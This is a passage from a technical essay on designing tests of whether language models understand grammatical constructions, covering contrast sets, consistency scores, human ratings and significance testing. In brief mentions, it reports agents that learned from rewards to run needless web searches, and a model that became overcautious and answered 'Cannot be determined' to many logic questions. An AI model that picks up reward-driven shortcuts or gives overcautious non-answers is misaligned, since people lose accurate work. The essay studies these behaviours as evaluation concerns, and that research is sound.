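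In one test, tuning a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. Tuning it again from the start with the largest direction blocked cut the shift by more than half.

The same remedy would be risky for constructions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the answer, like a stray pair of exclamation marks, from cues that are necessary but not sufficient, like word overlap. A construction's form is the second kind of cue. "Hammered the metal flat" can't be a resultative without the adjective after the object, so a model that ignored word order to avoid the shortcut would also be unable to recognize the construction.

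Models can learn to use a sentence pattern as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 facts, such as a place and its country, and gave each subject area its own sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% right with the familiar pattern and 93% when antonyms replaced key words, but only 40% with another area's pattern. The researchers conclude that syntax can override meaning. But their templates deliberately state only that two things are associated, so the pattern was one of the few signs of which kind of fact was needed. Relying on it therefore fits the training data. A person might also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", assuming a typo.

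The cue a model learns also depends on the other examples in its training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that all had a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The patch and the digits predicted the label equally well, and the model classified other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, that rate rose to 60.5%, because the digits alone no longer predicted the label.

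Adding depictives to ConTest-NLI should work similarly. Word order would no longer predict the answer, so the model would learn to use whatever distinguishes the depictives from the resultatives in the training data. If most of the added depictives contained "buy", the model would learn to use that word as a cue.

Models don't pick up every cue, though. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained with rewards to answer factual questions that carried a marker. They then searched the web up to 39 points more often on mathematics problems with the same marker, although searching didn't help there. When the marker was on the mathematics problems in training instead, it had almost no effect, and the model hardly improved at mathematics. A model may acquire a shortcut only for a task it is actually learning.

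### Construction-Aware LoRA

Another approach builds the constructions into the training method. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) reviews an early attempt, which gave BERT extra training on groups of sentences that share a construction and found little effect on later tasks. *Construction-Grammar Informed Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning for Language Models* (Yadla, 2025) modifies LoRA itself and tests the change on RoBERTa and GPT-2.

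Ordinary LoRA learns one pair of matrices for each weight matrix. Yadla's version learns a separate set for each of five constructions: the ditransitive, caused motion, the resultative, the "way" construction and the conative. A small network scores how relevant each construction is to the input, and the model mixes the five outputs in proportion to those scores. The training also adds a loss for each construction C:

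L = −E[log P(s | C)] + λ · E[max(0, log P(s′ | C) − τ)]

Here E is an average, s is a real instance of the construction and s′ is a sentence that violates it. The first term rewards the model for giving real instances a high probability, and the second is meant to penalise it for giving violations a log-probability above the threshold τ. But τ is 0.5, 1 or 2, and a log-probability is never above zero, so the second term as printed is always zero and the formula doesn't train the model on what a construction excludes. The code may differ from the formula.

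The evaluation mostly measures form. SyntaxGym, like BLiMP, tests grammar. On MNLI, the paper's only inference task, the method scored slightly below ordinary LoRA.

| Test | RoBERTa-large | Ordinary LoRA | Construction-Aware LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 76.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| SyntaxGym | 69.3 | 70.1 | 71.7 |
| MNLI | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.6 |

Construction-Aware LoRA outperforms ordinary LoRA, but it also trains more parameters, 6.1 million compared with 1.2 million. Some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters. Comparing it with an ordinary LoRA of 6.1 million parameters would show how much.

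Yadla also reports accuracy on tasks for each construction, without describing the tasks. The gains range from 1.2 points for the "way" construction to 3.5 for caused motion, and scores vary by about two to four points between repeated runs. Yadla attributes the larger gains to the constructions being more frequent, but the conative, which isn't common, gained 3.1 points, almost as much as the ditransitive.

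Yadla supports the claims about meaning with a few examples. Yadla reports that the tuned models reject "She donated him money", but that exclusion is arbitrary, not semantic. They are also said to correctly interpret a sentence about sneezing a napkin off a table, a stock example in the linguistics literature, but Yadla doesn't explain how RoBERTa or GPT-2 showed this.

### What a gain can mean

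A higher score after fine-tuning has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the tuned model has | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | A distinction it couldn't make before | The gain extends to new verbs and to lookalikes, and neither probes nor solved examples had brought out the distinction in the untuned model |
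| Easier access to old knowledge | A better way to use what it already knew | A probe finds the distinction in the untuned model, and a few solved examples or other inference data give much the same gain |
| Labelling rules | The line that these annotators draw | The gain is mostly on disputed items, and it shrinks with another team's labels or when the untuned model gets the full rules |
| A new shortcut | A visible feature that goes with the answer | Accuracy rises where the feature and the meaning agree and falls where they disagree |

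Evidence of new knowledge is the hardest to get, because the test must exclude anything the training could have supplied in another form. Mackintosh and colleagues kept the test verbs out of the training data, which is a good start. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) goes further, tuning a model on 92 of 112 logical rules and testing it on the other 20. The equivalent here would be to tune on seven constructions and test on the eighth.

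*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model can improve just by gaining easier access to knowledge it already has. Its method improves a model on multiple-choice tasks by removing a few neurons from one layer, which cannot add new knowledge.

Liu and Wu's ditransitive classifier is the clearest case of a model learning labelling rules, since most of the errors printed in the paper depend on how the annotators treated subordinate clauses.

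When McCoy and colleagues added training examples to remove one shortcut from BERT, the model learned a new one: that passives never go with "entailment". Other visible features can have similar effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to lose a fine-tuned behaviour after only a few corrective examples. Most of this effect came from the length of the training responses, and it disappeared when the experimenters made the lengths equal.

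If fine-tuning on ConTest-NLI had taught the models only a shortcut from form to meaning, their scores on the lookalikes should have fallen. Instead they rose by one and six items, although Llama was already at chance and had little room to fall. Knowledge that extends to lookalikes would have raised the scores more. The best fit is that fine-tuning made existing knowledge easier to access and taught the models labelling rules. In Scivetti and colleagues' experiment, three solved examples raised two other models' scores on the ordinary instances by more than thousands of training examples did for ConTest-NLI, though the solved examples came from the test's own templates.

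Mackintosh and colleagues describe a useful comparison, in which the model gets eight solved examples in its prompt and no tuning, but they report no scores from it for the small models. If Mistral scored about 63% that way, most of the ability that tuning seemed to add was already there. One could also tune Mistral on the same number of SNLI examples, which don't focus on constructions. If its score rose by the same 14 points, the gain would have come from practice at inference in general.

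## How to build a test

Almost every experiment described so far left in some surface cue that could have produced the right answers. Removing such cues is slow but not especially difficult, at least for one construction at a time. This section uses the ditransitive as its example throughout.

### The constraint and its cues

The first step is to write the constraint as a question that a stranger could answer. For "She made him a sandwich," the question is "Was he meant to receive something?" and not "Did he receive something?", because the sentence can be true even if he never got the sandwich.

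Then list the surface cues that usually go with a "yes", and an edit that would break each link.

| Cue | Why it usually works | How to break the link |
|---|---|---|
| The verb | "Give" and "send" nearly always involve a recipient | Keep the verb and change the answer |
| A person after the verb | Most recipients are people | Use people who receive nothing |
| A thing at the end | People give things, not conditions | Use the same noun with both answers |
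| Words shared with the question | A true conclusion often repeats the sentence | Ask the same question every time |
| What usually happens | People who bake for others hand over the cake | Describe a situation in which they might not |

*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that phrase length and whether the recipient is animate both affect how strongly a language model prefers the two-object form. Items with different answers should therefore be about equally long.

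### Writing a contrast set

A contrast set breaks these links by changing the right answer while leaving most of the sentence alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method for existing test sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They took an item, made small edits that usually changed the answer, and scored the original and edited versions together. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" modifies "demanded". A program that has learned only whether "with" usually attaches to "demanded" or "talks" will get one of the two wrong.

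"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that people who know the subject write the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the test set isn't skewed towards that model's quirks. Each edit took one to three minutes for most of the paper's ten datasets, so a thousand items is about a week's work.

For the ditransitive, three verbs give a first draft.

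| Verb | He was meant to receive something | He was not |
|---|---|---|
| make | She made him a sandwich | She made him a star |
| find | She found him a job | She found him a bore |
| leave | She left him a note | She left him a wreck |

Within each row, the verb, pronoun and word order are the same, so a model can't get the answer from any of them. In the right-hand column, the last phrase describes him.

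Some sentences in this draft are ambiguous. "She made him a star" can mean that she cut one out of paper, and "She left him a wreck" can mean that he inherited an old boat. The last noun also reveals the answer, since sandwiches, jobs and notes are things people give, while stars, bores and wrecks are here kinds of people or conditions. Adding a phrase to the end of each sentence makes its intended meaning clear, and adding two more sentences per verb keeps the noun from predicting the answer.

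| Verb | He was meant to receive something | He was not |
|---|---|---|
| make | a sandwich in five minutes; a star out of tinfoil | a star in five years; a sandwich expert in a week |
| find | a job at the docks; a drummer for the band | a bore at parties; a poor loser at chess |
| leave | a note at midnight; a wreck to restore | a wreck for months; a widower at forty |

"Star" and "wreck" now appear with both answers, and the drummer is a person he does receive. But the added phrases introduce a new cue, since four of the six sentences on the right mention a time, compared with two on the left. Another reader would probably find more, which is why Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one.

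Edits also fail more often than their writers expect. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a check of 529 edited restaurant reviews, each meant to change the opinion of the food or the service. In 89 of them, most readers saw no such change. The sample deliberately included every available failure, so the usual rate is lower, but still high enough to justify showing every edit to other people. Two language models acting as judges filtered out most of the failures but also rejected half of the good edits.

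### Unfit recipients and invented verbs

These sets test whether a model can tell a transfer from something else. Testing the limit on recipients requires separate items, because "Was the attic meant to receive something?" is a strange question. Comparing surprisals or asking which sentences sound natural works better.

| Two-object sentence | Natural? | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| She opened the tenant a beer | yes | She opened a beer for the tenant |
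| She opened the tenant a window | no | She opened a window for the tenant |
| She bought the car new tyres | yes | She bought new tyres for the car |
| She sent the attic the boxes | no | She sent the boxes to the attic |

A model that only checks for a person after the verb gets two of the four right. All the control sentences are natural, so they serve the same purpose as "or" in the "let alone" test. If the model has learned the constraint, its surprisal should rise more from the control to the two-object sentence in the two odd cases than in the other two.

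Test items with place names need care, because "London" in "She sent London the files" can mean the people who work there, as can "the border". *semantic-features* (2025) uses 450 sentence pairs of this kind. A human evaluator took the recipient as a person in the two-object version and as a place in the version with "to", as in "She sent the files to London". One can give the model such pairs and ask what "London" refers to in each sentence.

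Invented verbs remove the verb cue completely. "She norped him a blanket" suggests he was meant to have the blanket, while "She norped him under a blanket" suggests she moved him. Role swaps guard against models that always name the same participant as the recipient.

A sentence frame doesn't always tell people what an invented verb means. *Lexical Disambiguation in Verb Learning* found that English- and Mandarin-speaking adults did no better than chance on new verbs with two joined subjects, as in "The girl and the boy are gorping". That frame fits more than one kind of event. A model that scored at chance on such items would match people, so test designers should try each invented-verb item on people before using it.

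### Accuracy and consistency

Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every member right:

consistency = (1/K) Σ 1[every answer in set k is right]

where K is the number of sets and 1[...] means the same as in the "let alone" test.

Suppose that a test has 50 sets of four sentences, built like those for "make". The table gives a model's invented results.

| Sentence type | Right out of 50 |
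|---|---|
| a sandwich in five minutes | 50 |
| a star in five years | 48 |
| a star out of tinfoil | 35 |
| a sandwich expert in a week | 45 |

That is 178 right answers out of 200, or 89%. But the 22 errors make at least 15 sets inconsistent, and as many as 22 if no two are in the same set, so consistency is between 56% and 70%. If all 22 errors were in just six sets, accuracy would still be 89% but consistency would be 88%. Consistency is therefore lower when errors are spread across many sets, as happens when a cue fails on one type of sentence.

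Recent models can show a wide gap between the two scores. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and rephrased each in four ways, some of which should reverse the answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.6% and 96.9%.

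Part of such a gap between accuracy and consistency follows from arithmetic. A model that gets each of five answers right 90.4% of the time, independently, will get all five right 60% of the time. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. Results should also include the accuracy on each type of edit, which can vary widely. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, had little trouble with passives but a lot with contrapositives ("if not B, then not A").

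### What guessing and fixed rules would score

Test builders should work out what simple strategies would score before running any model. One such strategy, the noun rule in this table, is to answer "yes" if the last phrase names a thing and "no" if it names a kind of person or a condition. Here, "wreck" counts as a condition.

| Strategy | First draft: accuracy | First draft: consistency | Sets of four: accuracy | Sets of four: consistency |
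|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 6% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Noun rule | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The noun rule gets every sentence in the first draft right, so a high score on that draft would not have been evidence that a model grasps the construction's meaning. On the sets of four, the rule is still fairly accurate on individual sentences but never gets a whole set right. A rule that answers "no" whenever the sentence mentions a time gets 8 of the 12 sentences right but no complete set.

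On sentences with phrases like "demanded talks with", the program that Gardner and colleagues tested, from 2020 or earlier, followed a fixed strategy and nearly always chose the same attachment whatever came after "with". As a result, it found the right attachment in both the original and the edited sentence only 17% of the time. Tossing a coin between the two plausible attachments would have been right on both 25% of the time.

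A general leaning towards "yes" can also distort accuracy. Signal detection theory, which *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* recommends for human ratings, separates this leaning from the ability to tell the cases apart. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of "yes" items that get a "yes", the false-alarm rate is the share of "no" items that get one, and z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms and a model with 98% hits and 50% false alarms both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish the sentences about equally well, but the first has an accuracy of 84% and the second only 74%.

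### Getting reference judgments from people

It is better to have the sentences judged by native speakers who don't know the test's purpose, because the label its author had in mind isn't a good enough standard. *Beyond Memorization*, by contrast, took its human scores from its co-authors. It also helps to show each speaker only one sentence from each set, mixed with unrelated ones, because anyone who reads the sentence about the tinfoil star just after the one about the star in five years will see what the test is about.

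The test should use a rating, such as how sure respondents are, from 0 to 100, that he was meant to receive something, because judgments like this are graded. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that they depend on how frequent and plausible a sentence is, how much it taxes memory, what else the speaker could have said, and the context. They also vary between people, for instance with how much someone reads.

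Binary labels hide degrees of acceptability and can make a model look worse than it is. Weissweiler and colleagues describe a dispute in which one team compared language models with labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and found poor agreement. Another team then compared the models' probabilities with the ratings people had given the same sentences and found a strong positive correlation.

They have similar doubts about NLI. If someone says that a boy is depressed and also that he isn't, listeners rarely conclude that the speaker has contradicted herself. They look for a sensible interpretation, such as that he is sad but not ill. Under a strict "contradiction" label, that interpretation is a mistake. The same researchers also warn against instructions that train people to answer as they would in a logic class, since a model would then have to match an artificial way of reading.

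Their advice to vary the context is useful for the ditransitive because it can control for the fact that a cake baked for someone usually goes to that person. Suppose people read that a man's daughter had her birthday the next day and his oven was broken, followed by either "She baked him a cake" or "She baked a cake for him". If their average certainty that he was meant to have the cake is 75 after the first sentence and 40 after the second, the reference for the model is a shift of 35 points. A model whose certainty falls from 60 to 25 matches that shift. A binary label would mark this model right on both sentences, but it would do the same for a model whose certainty fell only from 51 to 49.

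Raters sometimes disagree because a sentence has two readings. The annotators in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) could reliably distinguish the readings of an ambiguous sentence and work out what each implied. So if ratings for "She made him a star" form two clusters, it helps to ask the raters which reading they had in mind, and then either add words that settle it or drop the sentence.

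Three raters per sentence, the number used for *CxMP*, are too few to reliably show when people disagree about it. If 70% of people would answer "yes" to a sentence, three raters will all answer "yes" 34% of the time, making the sentence look clear. Ten raters would all answer "yes" only 3% of the time. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that rating studies with three raters and 100 items, then the most common design, can usually detect only large differences between systems.

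People's consistency needs measuring too. If a typical person agrees with each label 95% of the time, and the disagreements are independent, that person will get all four members of a set right about 81% of the time. A model with a consistency of 80% would then be about as consistent as a typical person.

### A coding scheme for errors

Reading through errors gives weak evidence if researchers choose the categories afterwards, as Liu and Wu did. Gardner and colleagues recommend categorising the edits in advance.

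The categories are most useful if the competing explanations predict errors in different categories. The table gives such categories for the ditransitive. Its last row applies when the labelling rules exclude some sentences, as Liu and Wu's rules excluded if-clauses.

| Category | Follows meaning and the labelling rules | Follows meaning only | Follows the noun | Leans towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
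| Noun and meaning agree ("a sandwich in five minutes", "a star in five years") | few errors | few errors | few errors | many, all on "no" sentences |
| Noun and meaning disagree ("a star out of tinfoil") | few errors | few errors | nearly all wrong | few errors |
| A labelling rule decides ("If she makes him a sandwich", labelled "no") | few errors | nearly all wrong | nearly all wrong | nearly all wrong |

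Each column has a different pattern, so the results can rule out some explanations. Sentences that people disagreed on belong in a separate category, because errors on them are weak evidence for or against any explanation.

Two people should independently assign the sentences to categories before any model has answered them. The results should include the error rate in each category, not just the number of errors. Suppose 300 of the 400 test sentences contain if-clauses, and a model makes 30 of its 40 errors on those sentences. Its error rate is 10% both with and without if-clauses, so the 30 errors don't show a particular weakness with if-clauses.

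A test should record which wrong answers a model gives, because they can show why it failed. When Gu and Chen raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4, its consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. The model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, so it had become overcautious and had not started reversing the logic.

Some categories will be too small to support a conclusion. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses analysis software that reports an interval but no significance test for any slice with fewer than 25 pairs. The same rule would suit results for single verbs.

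### Comparisons for a claim about fine-tuning

If the claim is that fine-tuning taught a model the constraint, a good score after tuning isn't enough. At minimum, it needs these comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same model before tuning, with the full labelling rules and some solved examples in the prompt | The model already had the ability, or needed only to know the rules |
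| A simple classifier that sees only the verb and the last noun | The labels follow from surface cues |
| Test verbs that never occur in the training data | The model memorised which verbs go with "yes" |
| A lookalike construction that never occurs in the training data | The model learned to reject particular patterns |
| A separate set of sentences for deciding when to stop training | The researchers picked the version that suited the test |

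The untuned model is the comparison that papers most often lack, and the easiest to run.

If the simple classifier scores 80% and the tuned model 88%, much of the tuned model's score could come from the same cues the classifier uses. The tuned model's score on the 20% of sentences the classifier gets wrong is better evidence of whether it grasps the constraint. Training favours whichever cue is easiest for the model to use, so the classifier should also be run on the training data to show which cues were available.

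Sentences with the same verb must all go in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise, a model can learn "left him a widower" in training and get "left him a widower at forty" right from memory. To hold out a construction, one could train on sentences like "made him a star", labeled "no", and test on sentences like "found him a bore", in which nothing about him changes. Gardner and colleagues advise against training on contrast sets, because a model may pick up new shortcuts from the way people wrote them.

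Liu and Wu could have split their 5,500 sentences into 4,500 for training, 500 for choosing the version at which to stop training, and 500 for the final test. Choosing the version on the test sentences inflates its score. For a model with a true accuracy of 93%, the standard error on 500 sentences is about 1.1 points. If five equally good versions made independent errors, the best score among them would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Versions of one model share most of their errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the claimed advantage over Qwen3-Max was only 3.8 points.

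If researchers use a probe to show that tuning changed the model's internal vectors, they also need a decoy division, as they do for the "so ... that" sentences.

### A significance test

Comparing two versions of a model on the same items calls for a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the items that exactly one version gets right. The approximate formula becomes unreliable when there are fewer than 25 such items, and in that case *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test, which treats each of these items as a coin toss.

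With contrast sets, the natural unit of analysis is the whole set, because its four sentences aren't independent. Suppose tuning raises consistency on 50 sets from 48% to 66%, as follows.

| | Tuned: all right | Tuned: some wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned: all right | 19 | 5 |
| Untuned: some wrong | 14 | 12 |

The versions differ on 19 sets, and the tuned one wins 14 of them. The probability of a split at least this uneven from 19 tosses of a fair coin is

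p = 2 · [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + ... + C(19,5)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 · 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.064

where C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k sets out of 19. An improvement of 18 points therefore misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How many items

The solution is more sets. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number needed. If d is the share of items on which the two versions differ and g is the gap to be detected, then

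n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − g²) / g² ≈ 7.85 · (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 comes from wanting to detect a real gap 80% of the time. In the example, d is 19/50, or 0.38. To detect a 10-point gap, a test would need 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 sets, which is 1,160 sentences. Writing them would take one or two weeks at the pace Gardner and colleagues report.

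Liu and Wu's models differed on 53 of 500 sentences, and the gap was 3.8 points. A test planned to detect a gap of that size would need about 570 sentences, so theirs was a little too small.

The same formula also gives the smallest gap that a finished test could reliably have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports 8.3 points for a test with 35 differing items out of 200. For the 50 contrast sets above, the figure is about 24 points. A test can still detect smaller gaps, but it will miss them too often. Card and colleagues add that when a small test finds a significant difference, the difference is probably exaggerated.

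The formula assumes independent items, but the ditransitive sets have to reuse verbs because few English verbs allow both "made him a sandwich" and "made him a star". Besides "make", these verbs include "find", "leave", "call" ("called him a taxi", "called him a liar") and "name" ("named him a price", "named him a suspect"), and not many more. With 300 sets spread over five verbs, a model that misinterprets "leave" will fail on many sets at once.

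The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 60 sets per verb and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.95, so the 300 sets carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. Such corrections can change conclusions. Kotawala checked nine pairs of neighbouring models on a public leaderboard and found that the benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs, or six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

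Adding more verbs would improve the test much more than adding sentences with "leave". Because this list of verbs is short, a good part of the test should consist of items with unfit recipients and invented verbs, which don't depend on it.

For a design this uneven, Card and colleagues recommend simulation over formulas. The researcher guesses how often each version will be right for each verb, generates a thousand simulated test results from those guesses, runs the planned significance test on each, and counts how often the difference is significant. If it is significant in fewer than 800, the test needs more verbs or more sets. The simulation takes a few minutes, and the guesses can come from a pilot with a couple of dozen sets.
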